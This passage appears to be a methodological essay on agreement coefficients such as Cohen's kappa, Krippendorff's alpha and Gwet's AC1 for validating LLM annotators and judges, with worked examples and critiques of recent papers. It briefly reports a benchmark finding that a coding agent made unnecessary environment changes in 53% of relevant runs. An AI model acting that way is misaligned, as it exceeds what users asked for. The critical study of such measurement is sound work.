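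Kappa is easier to defend if p_e is treated as the agreement an annotator could reach by knowing only how common the categories are, rather than as an estimate of guessing. The people in the bar experiment were evidently looking at the bars, so correcting for this kind of agreement was of little use. The correction is more useful with an LLM, because a model that can't apply a category may fall back on the most common label. Kappa reveals that habit whether or not anyone guessed, but the bar experiment is a good reason not to read a kappa of 0.695 as the share of messages that the LLM "really" understood.

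### What the correction leaves in

Chance agreement depends only on the row and column totals. Any agreement between the two annotators beyond what those totals predict raises kappa, whatever its cause.

A shared misreading is one such cause. Suppose the tutoring codebook excludes routine checks such as "Does that make sense?" from the probing questions, and both the person and the LLM overlook the exclusion. Their matching errors then count as agreement beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

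The material may also mislead all the annotators in the same way. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of tests where an LLM plays a human user. If the imitation is poor, judges can agree perfectly about conversations that real users would never have had. Missing words in tutoring transcripts would likewise lead annotators to make the same mistakes.

Leaked answers raise kappa more directly. Suppose the file given to the LLM still contained the reference labels for 200 of the 1,000 messages, and the model copied them. On the other 800, it matched the reference 640 times, or 80%. The total is again 840 matches, and the table could be identical to the one above. If the category rates are the same in both parts, kappa on those 800 messages is only (0.80 − 0.475) / 0.525, or 0.62. This figure can't be calculated from the full table, so the only protection is to check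 what the model was given. The same applies to a public dataset whose labels may have been in the model's training data.

Errors in the reference stay in the calculation too, raising kappa where the LLM repeats them and lowering it where the LLM is right.

Kappa also does not distinguish consistent errors from scattered ones. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this as a weakness of kappa measures and of Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM labelled 70 probing questions as explanations. If all 70 came at the end of a long explanation, one more sentence in the codebook might fix most of these errors, but it would not if they had nothing in common. Kappa is 0.695 in both cases, so someone has to read the 70 messages to find out which is true.

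### When to use a different coefficient

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed annotators who label every item, with one label per item and no order among the categories. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, bases the choice of measure on the type of data, the number of annotators and whether any labels are missing. Caban turns similar considerations into rules, which for categories come down to this:

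| Labels | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed annotators, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed annotators, ordered categories | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more labels on every item, always the same number, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more labels on every item, ordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some labels missing, or a number of labels that varies between items | Krippendorff's alpha |

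An LLM and a set of adjudicated reference labels count as two annotators, even if several people contributed to the reference. If different crowdworkers labelled different items and nobody combined their answers, there is no single reference annotator whose rates can be used to calculate p_e. Caban calls kappa mathematically invalid in such cases. That seems too strong to me for a comparison with one LLM, since the result still describes agreement with the pool as a whole, though not with any person in it.

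Two runs of the same model don't qualify either, since comparing them measures only consistency.

**Weighted kappa.** Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally. On a five-point scale for the quality of an explanation, a 4 against a 5 would cost as much as a 1 against a 5. Cohen's weighted version of 1968 gives each kind of mismatch a weight and compares the weighted disagreement observed, D_o, with the amount expected by chance, D_e:

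weighted κ = 1 − D_o / D_e

Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two coders sorted 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks. They treat checks as halfway between the other two categories. The coders disagreed on 12 utterances. On six, one coder chose statement and the other chose request, a disagreement with a weight of 1. On the other six, one chose request and the other chose check, a disagreement with a weight of 0.5. The observed weighted disagreement is therefore D_o = (6 + 3) / 100 = 0.09. The weighted disagreement expected by chance was 0.49, so weighted kappa was 0.816, compared with 0.801 without weights. Researchers should fix the weights before collecting the labels, as Banerjee and colleagues specify, because otherwise they could pick weights that raise kappa.

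**Fleiss' kappa.** With three or more annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't, so Fleiss used the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two people call a message an explanation and a third calls it praise, one of the three pairs agrees and the message scores one third. The average score over all messages replaces p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squared category rates, with each rate pooled over all annotators. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace years of confusion to the name, so a paper that reports only "kappa" for three annotators doesn't tell readers which coefficient it used.

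**Krippendorff's alpha.** Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 − D_o / D_e. This is the same form as weighted kappa, but it pools the annotators' rates as Scott did. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing data. The researcher chooses a distance between labels to suit the scale. For unordered categories, every mismatch has a distance of 1, and alpha differs from pi only by a small-sample adjustment. In the tutoring table, alpha is also 0.695. With two annotators and 20 items, a pi of 0.50 would correspond to an alpha of 0.51.

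Alpha can also handle items with several labels each, but it needs a measure of distance between sets of labels, and different measures give different alphas for the same annotations. A separate yes-or-no table for each category, with its own kappa, is easier to interpret.

A single coefficient for all annotators can be the wrong choice even when there are many, because it can hide how much less the LLM agrees with people than they agree with each other. Suppose three people and an LLM label the same messages, and someone computes one alpha for all four. Only three of the six pairs include the LLM. If the people match each other on 90% of messages and the LLM matches each of them on 70%, the average agreement is 80%, which is higher than the LLM's agreement with any of the people. It is better to report alpha for the people alone and a separate kappa between the LLM and the reference.

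### A survey of current practice

In August 2026 Caban reported how 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 had handled these choices. The papers concern the evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a flight. According to the survey, 26 of them gave no chance-corrected statistic of any kind. Another 11 used a coefficient that did not fit their design, such as an unweighted kappa for an ordered scale, 5 gave only raw agreement, and 2 chose a suitable coefficient but did not properly explain how to interpret it. That leaves 11 papers that met the standard and 44, or 80%, that did not. (The five with only raw agreement have no chance correction either, so on this breakdown the count of 26 should be 31.)

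Caban classified the papers alone and then had three LLMs from different developers classify them from the full texts. The four raters agreed well on which coefficient each paper had used (alpha = 0.83), but much less on whether the paper had used it properly (alpha = 0.55). Their estimates of the share of papers with improper use ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the LLMs gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

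Caban picked papers to cover different kinds of failure, which inflates the 80% figure, so it should not be read as an estimate for the field. Five of the 55 papers contained no rating study, and leaving them out gives 78%. Several of the best-known papers in the largest group score agents with a fixed automatic test, such as running a program to see whether it works. These papers have no second annotator, so kappa cannot be computed, and Caban accepts that reliability in this sense is undefined for them. They do lack a comparison between the automatic test and human judgement.

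Caban cites a comparison by Gurram in which a program marked answers by looking for expected strings of text. Two people who judged the same answers had a kappa of 0.835 with each other, but the program's kappa with each of them was 0.049.

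## When a category is rare or nearly universal

Two annotators can match on more than nine items in ten and still have a kappa near zero if nearly all the items belong to one category. A low kappa, like the 0.049 between the string-matching program and its human judges, therefore doesn't by itself show that annotators rarely agree. Researchers who get a low kappa despite high agreement often switch to a coefficient that gives a higher value. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they want to claim about the labels.

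### One annotator at three prevalences

Suppose an LLM recognises 90% of complaints and also labels 90% of the other messages correctly. Three shops use it on 1,000 messages each, and the shops differ only in how many complaints they receive:

| Prevalence | Complaints found | Complaint labels that are right | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
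| 5% | 45 of 50 | 45 of 140 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 108 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

In the second shop, the LLM finds 45 of the 50 complaints. It also mislabels 10% of the other 950 messages, which adds 95 false alarms, so it uses the complaint label 140 times in all. The calculation is then:

- p_o = (45 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.90
- p_e = 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824
- κ = (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43

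Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives a general formula for annotators who are equally accurate on both labels and make their errors independently. For an LLM that is right 90% of the time, compared with a perfect reference, it reduces to

κ = *q*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.0625)

where *q* is the prevalence. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when half the items belong to the category and shrinks towards zero at both extremes. Kappa is therefore 0.43 at a prevalence of 95% as well as at 5%. If nearly every item belongs to a category, "not in the category" is the rare label, and the same difficulty arises.

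The LLM labels a given message the same way in all three shops, but its complaint labels are not equally useful. In the first shop 90% of them are right, in the second about a third, and in the third one in twelve. Raw agreement does not reflect this difference.

Most of the loss in kappa at low prevalence comes from false alarms. If the LLM in the second shop found the five complaints it missed, kappa would rise only from 0.43 to 0.47. Cutting the false alarms from 95 to 10 would raise kappa to 0.85. For a rare category, it usually helps to work on the exclusions in the codebook first.

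Kappa between two people falls in the same way. The pair in the earlier example, who are each right 90% of the time, had a kappa of 0.64, but it would be only 0.25 if 5% of items belonged to the category. A lower kappa on a rarer category therefore doesn't prove that the annotators understood it less well.

### The kappa paradox and three remedies

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. The first, high raw agreement with a low kappa, is what most people now mean by "the kappa paradox". The second concerns annotators who use a category at different rates, like the strict and lenient pair in the previous section.

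Gwet gives an extreme example of high agreement with a low kappa. Two raters decided whether each of 125 people had a certain trait, and both said yes for 118 of them. One rater said no for two of the others, and the second said no for the remaining five. Raw agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Gwet finds this counterintuitive, since one would expect such raters to be reliable. That expectation is natural given the 118 matches, but the raters never said no about the same person, so the data provide no evidence that either can recognise a person without the trait.

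Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy, in a companion paper the same year, was to give agreement separately for each label. Let *a* be the number of items on which both annotators say yes, *d* the number on which both say no, and *b* and *c* the numbers on which only one says yes. In the shop with 5% complaints:

- positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 90 / 190 = 0.47
- negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) = 1,710 / 1,810 = 0.94

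Positive agreement is equal to the F1 score. Neither positive nor negative agreement corrects for chance, so each tends to be high for a common label and low for a rare one. Reporting both at least shows which label has the lower agreement.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. It sets chance agreement at one half whatever the annotators do:

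PABAK = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1 = 0.80

With two categories, this equals the S coefficient. It only rescales raw agreement, moving 50% to zero, so it can't distinguish between annotators with the same raw agreement.

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, keeps the idea of estimating chance agreement from the labels but uses a different model of guessing. Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on items they can't classify, and that a guess is a coin toss, which produces a match half the time. The difficulty is to find out how often they guess. Annotators who guessed on everything would split evenly between yes and no, so Gwet treats a lopsided split as a sign that they guessed little. If *p* is the average of the two annotators' rates for yes, the estimated share of items with guessing is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and chance agreement is half of that:

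p_e = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In the shop with 5% complaints, *p* is (0.05 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.095. Chance agreement is then 0.172, compared with 0.824 under Cohen's formula, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 0.88. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, Gwet's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the annotators label entirely at random.

### Testing the remedies on useless annotators

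A good measure should give a low score to an annotator that knows nothing about the category. The table compares the LLM from the second shop with two such annotators, again at a prevalence of 5%. One answers "absent" every time. The other says "present" for a random 5% of items, and its values are the averages to expect over many items:

| Measure | Right on 90% of each label | Always "absent" | Random 5% "present" |
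|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive agreement | 0.47 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Negative agreement | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The LLM that finds 45 of 50 complaints scores lowest of the three on both PABAK and AC1. A team that used either coefficient to choose a model would pick the one that never finds a complaint. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, a paper on items with several labels each, Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out the general problem that both coefficients can be well above zero for annotators who label independently, as long as they all assign a label very rarely or all assign it almost always.

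AC1 goes wrong because it assumes that guesses are coin tosses. An LLM that falls back on the common label doesn't split its guesses evenly, and the formula counts its lopsided labels as evidence that it hardly guessed at all. For the same reason, AC1 rises across the three shops from 0.80 to 0.88 and then 0.89, even though the share of complaint labels that are right falls from 90% to 8%.

### Is a low kappa an artefact?

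Another argument against kappa is that its value depends on a few items when a category is very rare. Gwet's two raters both said yes for 118 people. If they had both said no for one of those people, kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.20, while AC1 would have stayed at 0.94. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found a similar difference in simulations in 2022, which Menzner and Leidner summarise. When several raters made yes-or-no judgements, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend it where skewed prevalence and small samples make kappa unstable.

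Kappa is unstable here, but AC1 is steady largely because it hardly depends on the rare label. A confidence interval around kappa addresses the instability more directly by showing how uncertain the value is.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the two coefficients measure different things. Kappa is zero whenever the annotators' labels are unrelated, whereas AC1 can then be positive or negative. On this view, a kappa near zero on a rare category correctly indicates that the labels contain little or no evidence that the two annotators pick out the same items. The annotators may still be good at the task, since a sample with three true cases provides little evidence of their ability.

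Researchers also disagree about whether a shared "no" should count toward agreement. Menzner and Leidner give an example for each side. Engineers inspecting an aircraft leave most boxes on a defect checklist empty, and their agreement that a part is sound is valuable if they examined it. But people who dispute whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will also agree that it shows no other animal, so adding more animals to the list would raise their measured agreement without resolving their dispute.

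Which statistic to use therefore depends on the claim. Raw agreement can support a claim that nearly all items belong to the common category, even if kappa is low. High raw agreement gives almost no support to claims about the rare items, such as how many there are or which ones they are, and neither PABAK nor AC1 adds the missing evidence.

### Near-zero kappas in recent AI papers

Three papers from 2026 report the problem and attribute it to prevalence. Many of the underlying counts can be recovered from their published figures, and these counts show how far prevalence explains the problem in each paper.

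Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used an LLM to find and summarise 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two researchers compared 100 of the summaries with the original posts and judged whether each was factual and whether it was complete. They print three measures of their agreement side by side:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
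| Factual | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Complete | 93% | 0.19 | 0.92 |

The factual row is consistent with one researcher rejecting five summaries and the other seven, with two rejected by both. The completeness row is consistent with three and six rejections, with one in common. After discussing their differences, the researchers judged 93% of the summaries factual and 96% complete. The evidence supports their claim that the summaries are mostly sound, because each researcher, judging separately, found only a few bad ones. The low kappa would matter to someone who wanted to identify the bad summaries, because the researchers agreed on only two of the ten that at least one of them considered non-factual.

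Rowe and colleagues go too far when they conclude that agreement was strong at every stage. Two researchers checked 14 of the LLM's labels for one feature, the person or group affected by the harm. One accepted all 14 and the other rejected two, which makes kappa zero and AC1 0.84. Fourteen items are too few to tell whether the first researcher was right to accept everything or was not paying attention. Kappa and AC1 were close in another check, at 0.78 and 0.82, because the researchers drew 50 posts that the LLM had classed as describing AI harm and 50 that it had not.

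In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the reasoning steps of AI agents working on scientific tasks, for instance as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and link related steps. Three experts reviewed the labels and links from 25 of 626 runs and marked each correct or incorrect. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of incorrect labels and rely instead on a prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853, which they call substantial agreement.

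The first expert rejected 39 of about 540 step labels and the second rejected four, with no overlap. Of 433 links, the first rejected 56 and the second rejected one, again with no overlap. The third expert agreed with the first somewhat better, with kappas of 0.20 for steps and 0.23 for links. The experts seldom objected to the LLM's work, but the first two experts' rejection rates differed too much to conclude that the experts agreed on what an error was.

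Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the experts agreed with the LLM on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%, and conclude that the LLM performs within the range of human experts. This comparison is misleading because agreement with the LLM is just the share of its labels that an expert accepted. When two experts reject different labels, they disagree with each other on all of those labels, so they agree with each other less often than either accepts the LLM's labels. The first expert accepted 92.8% of the step labels and the second 99.3%, and they matched on 92.1%. A reviewer who approved every label without reading it would have raised the LLM's figure further. To compare the LLM with experts, the team would have needed experts to label the steps themselves.

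The matching totals suggest that the experts judged only the links the LLM had drawn. If so, their review could not detect links the LLM had left out. Such omissions could also affect the paper's best-known finding, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, because the team identified ignored evidence partly by the lack of a link to a later step.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents do things nobody asked for, has the weakest support for its LLM judge. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the log of each run and decides, among other things, whether the agent made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, or used excessive computing resources. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the team compared the judge's answers with their majority verdict. Raw agreement was 92.5% on changes to the environment and 93.5% on resources,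 which the main text describes as strong. The kappas, reported in an appendix, are −0.01 and −0.02.

Do and colleagues explain that violations were so rare that chance agreement was close to one, and a few disagreements were enough to push kappa below zero. The arithmetic is right, but Gemini also appears to have missed every violation the human majority found. Given how rare violations were, the figures for changes to the environment fit only one table, in which the human majority found one violation in the 200 runs and Gemini found 14 others. For resources, the counts that best fit the results of all three judges the team tried are three for the human majority and ten for Gemini, again with none in common. A judge that always answered "no violation" would have matched the human majority more often than Gemini did on both questions, in 99.5% of runs for environment changes and 98.5% for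 resources.

A good kappa is still possible when a category is rare, but violations were so rare in this sample that it could not show whether the judge recognises them. Some of the 14 flags may have been real violations that the people missed, but the check can't establish this. The team also noticed that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where it suspects the judges lost track. That would be a weakness of the judges rather than an effect of prevalence.

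One of the paper's main results is that a particular agent made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of the runs that involved executing or testing code. This figure comes from the same Gemini judge, and the validation provides no support for it. If violations really are that common in those runs, human labels for 50 of the runs would have provided about 25 violations on which to test the judge.

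Kappa was informative on another question in the same study, where the judges decided whether the agent had failed to read the right files. Gemini reached a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3.2, although the two weaker judges each had 85% raw agreement with the human labels. All three judges were compared with the same human labels, so prevalence in those labels can't explain the gap.

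The choice of coefficient can even reverse a conclusion. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed individual points from reviews of research papers, some of them written by people and some by AI. These are the results for points written by people:

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the point correct? | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
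| Does it give enough evidence? | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The paper concludes from AC1 that scientists largely agree about correctness and evidence, and that significance is the most subjective question. By kappa, they agreed most on significance. For correctness, the figures imply that both scientists gave the less common verdict on about 11 points, and that only one of them did on 87. They agreed that most points fell on one side, but not about which points were the exceptions. The table also describes an AC1 of 0.81 as "almost perfect", a phrase from a scale for kappa. Vach and Gerke warn against using that scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

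### What to decide and what to print

A researcher who computes several coefficients and keeps the highest will nearly always find a reassuring one when a category is rare. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient in advance and treating any others as a check on how much the result depends on that choice. For an LLM's labels, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before comparing any labels, write down what they are for. If people will use them to find or count rare items, make Cohen's kappa for that category the main coefficient. If the only claim is that nearly all items are acceptable, plan to report the share each annotator accepted, and don't present it as agreement about the exceptions.
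2. Estimate how many rare items the sample will contain. At a prevalence of 5%, 200 random messages include about ten complaints. If that is too few, add likely cases and weight the results back to the natural rate.
3. Print the prevalence according to each annotator and all four counts from the agreement table. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.
4. Put positive and negative agreement beside kappa, along with the raw agreement of a rule that always gives the common label.
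5. If neither annotator used the rare label at all, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero. Report that the sample contained no cases, not that agreement was perfect.

For the shop with 5% complaints, the entry would be: "Of 1,000 items, 50 are complaints in the reference and 140 are complaints according to the LLM. Both label 45 as complaints, only the reference labels 5, only the LLM labels 95, and neither labels the other 855. Kappa is 0.43, positive agreement is 0.47, and negative agreement is 0.94. Raw agreement is 90%, compared with 95% for always answering 'not a complaint'."

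## Reporting each category, and what an average hides

One kappa describes both of the shop's labels, because any disagreement about "complaint" is also a disagreement about "not a complaint". With three or more labels, agreement can be good on one and poor on another. In the tutoring example, overall kappa was 0.695 even though the LLM found only a quarter of the probing questions. A separate kappa for each category shows such gaps.

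### Category kappa

To compute kappa for one category, merge all the others into "not this category" and treat the result as a two-by-two table. For probing questions, the reference and the LLM both applied the label to 25 messages, the reference alone to 75 and the LLM alone to 45. Neither applied it to the other 855. An explanation that the LLM mistook for praise now counts as a match, because both annotators said it was not a probing question. The calculation is the usual one:

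- p_o = (25 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.880
- p_e = 0.10 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.844
- κ = (0.880 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.036 / 0.156 = 0.23

The same steps for all three categories give:

| Category | Reference | LLM | Both | p_o | p_e | Category kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 600 | 630 | 540 | 0.850 | 0.526 | 0.68 |
| Praise | 300 | 300 | 275 | 0.950 | 0.580 | 0.88 |
| Probing question | 100 | 70 | 25 | 0.880 | 0.844 | 0.23 |

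Raw agreement is higher for probing questions than for explanations, but only because most messages are plainly not probing questions.

Suppose a trainer wants examples of good probing questions and opens the 70 messages that the LLM labelled as such. According to the reference labels, 45 of them are something else, and the LLM gave other labels to 75 real examples. The trainer would have far less trouble with the LLM's praise labels, since 275 of the 300 are right.

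Poor labels also shrink any effect measured with them. Suppose students' replies are on average ten words longer after a probing question than after other messages. Of the messages the LLM labels as probing questions, 36% really are, compared with 8% of the rest. A comparison based on the LLM's labels would therefore show a difference of about 2.8 words, provided that the reference is right and the LLM's errors are unrelated to reply length. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) derives a general version of this result. If two diagnoses are interchangeable, the difference between the diagnosed and undiagnosed groups shrinks to kappa times its true size. The relevant kappa is the one for the category under study, so a researcher who relied on the overall 0.70 would expect much less shrinkage than actually occurs.

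Category kappa gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit every user. Warrens describes a version by Bloch and Kraemer in which the researcher chooses the weights beforehand. For probing questions, this version of kappa is 0.19 if only missed cases matter and 0.29 if only false alarms do, so the LLM does badly on both types of error.

### Overall kappa as a weighted average

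Overall kappa is a weighted average of the category kappas, where each category's weight is the denominator of its kappa, 1 − p_e. Kraemer showed this for annotators who use the categories at the same rates, and Warrens (2011) proved in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* that it also holds when their rates differ.

The proof for single categories is short. Every mismatch involves two categories. If the reference says "probing question" and the LLM says "explanation", the message is a mismatch in the table for probing questions and in the table for explanations, and a match in the table for praise. Adding up the mismatches in all the category tables therefore gives exactly twice the number in the full table. The same is true of the mismatches expected by chance. Each category's numerator, p_o − p_e, is the share of mismatches expected minus the share observed, so the numerators add up to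 2(p_o − p_e) for the full table. The denominators add up to 2(1 − p_e), and the twos cancel. For the tutoring messages:

overall κ = (0.324 + 0.370 + 0.036) / (0.474 + 0.420 + 0.156) = 0.730 / 1.050 = 0.695

Explanation has 45% of the weight, praise 40% and probing question 15%. If both annotators apply a category to a share *q* of the items, its weight is proportional to 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.50 for a category applied to half the items, 0.18 for one applied to a tenth, and 0.02 for one applied to a hundredth.

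Because a rare category has so little weight in overall kappa, a model can stop using that label entirely without lowering the score. Suppose the LLM labeled as explanations all 70 messages it had labeled "probing question". It would lose 25 correct probing questions but gain 40 correct explanations. Raw agreement would rise from 0.840 to 0.855, and overall kappa from 0.695 to 0.704. A team that chose its prompt by overall kappa would therefore pick the version that never identifies a probing question.

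Warrens illustrates the theorem with survey data on religion. The two "annotators" are the same 2,574 people at two times, since the table compares their affiliation at age 16 with their affiliation in 2004. Kappa here measures how stable affiliation was, but the arithmetic is the same:

| Affiliation | At 16 | In 2004 | Category kappa | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 55.4% | 54.5% | 0.707 | 42% |
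| Catholic | 33.3% | 27.2% | 0.763 | 36% |
| Jewish | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.861 | 4% |
| None or other | 8.8% | 16.0% | 0.357 | 18% |

Overall kappa is 0.668. The smallest group has the highest category kappa, so a rare category can still show strong agreement. "None or other" has the lowest, largely because many people moved into it after leaving a church. Anyone interested in how Americans leave religion would need that category's kappa, which can't be worked out from the overall figure.

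### Overall kappa or the unweighted mean?

An alternative to overall kappa is the unweighted mean kappa, which counts each category equally. For the tutoring messages it is (0.68 + 0.88 + 0.23) / 3, or 0.60. This is 0.10 lower than overall kappa because probing questions count for a third of the mean instead of 15%. The unweighted mean would also have revealed the problem with the model that stopped using that label, falling from 0.60 to 0.53 while overall kappa rose.

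The unweighted mean of the category kappas is noisy when some categories are rare. For example, a fourth category, "farewell", might apply to only two of the 1,000 messages. Its kappa is 1 if the LLM finds both and makes no other farewell errors, and 0 if the LLM never uses the label. Two messages can thus move the mean of four categories by about 0.25, while overall kappa hardly changes. With a long codebook, the unweighted mean can depend mostly on a few categories with a handful of cases each.

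The better average depends on whether the user cares about messages or categories. Overall kappa suits someone who wants to know how reliable the labels are across a typical collection of messages. Someone who will write a paragraph about each category needs reliable labels in all of them, so the unweighted mean is a better fit. A researcher could also weight each category by its importance, as long as they choose the weights before anyone has seen the results.

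Neither the overall kappa nor the unweighted mean of the category kappas shows how much the categories differ, and the two can be close even when the spread is large. In Warrens's religion data, the unweighted mean is 0.672 and the overall kappa is 0.668, yet the category kappas differ by about 0.5. The stable Jewish category and the unstable "none or other" category happen to balance out.

### Merging categories

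A team that finds a weak category may be tempted to merge it with a neighbour. With three categories, merging any two leaves the third against everything else, so the possible results are simply the three category kappas:

| Categories merged | Mismatches between them | Expected from shuffled labels | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and probing question | 110 | 105 | 0.88 |
| Praise and probing question | 10 | 51 | 0.68 |
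| Explanation and praise | 40 | 369 | 0.23 |

Merging explanations with probing questions raises kappa from 0.70 to 0.88 without changing any judgement about a message, but it also removes the distinction between the two, which an education researcher would probably care about most.

The middle columns show why some mergers raise kappa and others lower it. The whole table has 160 mismatches, 30% of the 525 expected from shuffled labels. Merging two categories raises kappa if the mismatches between them exceed 30% of the number expected for that pair, and lowers it if they are below 30%. There were 110 mismatches between explanations and probing questions, slightly more than expected from shuffled labels. Mismatches between praise and either of these categories were rare.

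Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that in any table with three or more categories, apart from trivial exceptions, merging some pair of categories raises kappa and merging another lowers it. One of the examples comes from Cohen's original 1960 article, in which each parent in 200 pairs chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa between fathers and mothers was 0.492. Merging two of the descriptions changes it to 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560, depending on which two are merged.

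Repeated merging can change kappa much more. Warrens's other example sorts about 3,500 British fathers and sons into five occupational classes, with a kappa of 0.182 between father and son. Merging classes one step at a time raises kappa to 0.255, then 0.329, and finally 0.406 when only two groups remain. A different series of mergers lowers it to −0.282. A kappa computed after merging therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the mergers and when.

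Warrens therefore warns against merging categories on statistical grounds alone, because the merged categories may no longer make sense. A rise in kappa after merging two categories is still useful, since it shows that annotators confuse them. The first thing to try is a clearer rule for telling them apart. Merging is reasonable if the research question doesn't need the distinction, and then the report should give kappa before and after. Because merging can change kappa, overall kappas from codebooks with different numbers of categories are hard to compare, even on the same texts.

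### Items with several labels

When a message can carry several labels, each label already has its own yes-or-no table, so calculating its kappa doesn't require merging the other categories. The difficult part is summarizing the kappas across categories.

Menzner and Leidner propose averaging raw agreement and chance agreement separately over all the labels, then applying the usual formula to the two averages. They show that the result is a weighted average of the individual labels' coefficients. With chance agreement computed as in Scott's pi, a label with prevalence *p* has a weight of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting these weights because nobody chooses them, yet they determine how much each label contributes to the summary.

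Their worked example has three annotators, four news sentences and 31 types of bias. This is far too little data to draw conclusions about the task, but it is enough to show the arithmetic. The summary value is 0.232. The values for the 11 labels that anyone used range from −0.125 for political bias to 1.00 for faulty analogy, which all three annotators found in the same sentence. Without faulty analogy, the summary would fall to 0.14. The 20 labels that nobody used have no weight in this summary, but dropping them lowers a summary based on AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65.

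Pooling the yes-or-no decisions for all labels into one table and computing a single kappa inflates kappa when some labels are common and others rare. Suppose two annotators each apply one label to a random 70% of messages and another to a random 5%, independently of each other. Kappa for each label is zero on average, but in the pooled table raw agreement is 0.74 and chance agreement is 0.53, which gives a kappa of 0.45. The pooled kappa is positive because both annotators use the first label more often than the second, even though they agree on individual messages only by chance. Menzner and Leidner avoid this problem by calculating chance agreement for each label separately and then averaging the results.

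An average can also hide blank answers. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a study in which LLMs devise and then apply their own categories, measures agreement with a form of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. The paper points out that two empty sets count as agreement. Models using their own codebooks left roughly a quarter to two fifths of the texts unlabeled. These include texts for which a model returned nothing at all, so two runs that both fail on a text count as agreeing about it. Average alpha was 0.76 to 0.92 between repeated runs of the same model and 0.66 to 0.72 between different models, but neither range means much without the share of texts that received a label.

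### How uneven LLM agreement is

Agreement can differ widely between categories even when it is high overall. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) used seven LLMs to sort descriptions of laboratory tests by format. On a set of 1,097 tests, kappa exceeded 0.9 for every pair of models. On another set of 226, it was above 0.8 for most pairs, and the remaining disagreements were concentrated in two classes, tests on whole organisms and tests without cells. Three other studies report values by category.

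**Advice from medical chatbots.** Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models judge chatbots' answers to invented questions about mental health. For each answer, a model decided whether it suggested managing the symptoms at home ("manage"), seeking medical care ("visit"), or getting a laboratory test or a specialist ("resource"). There were no human labels, so the kappas measure agreement between models. These are the results for two of the categories:

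| Models compared | Manage: raw agreement | Manage: κ | Resource: raw agreement | Resource: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% | 0.000 | 97.6% | 0.000 |
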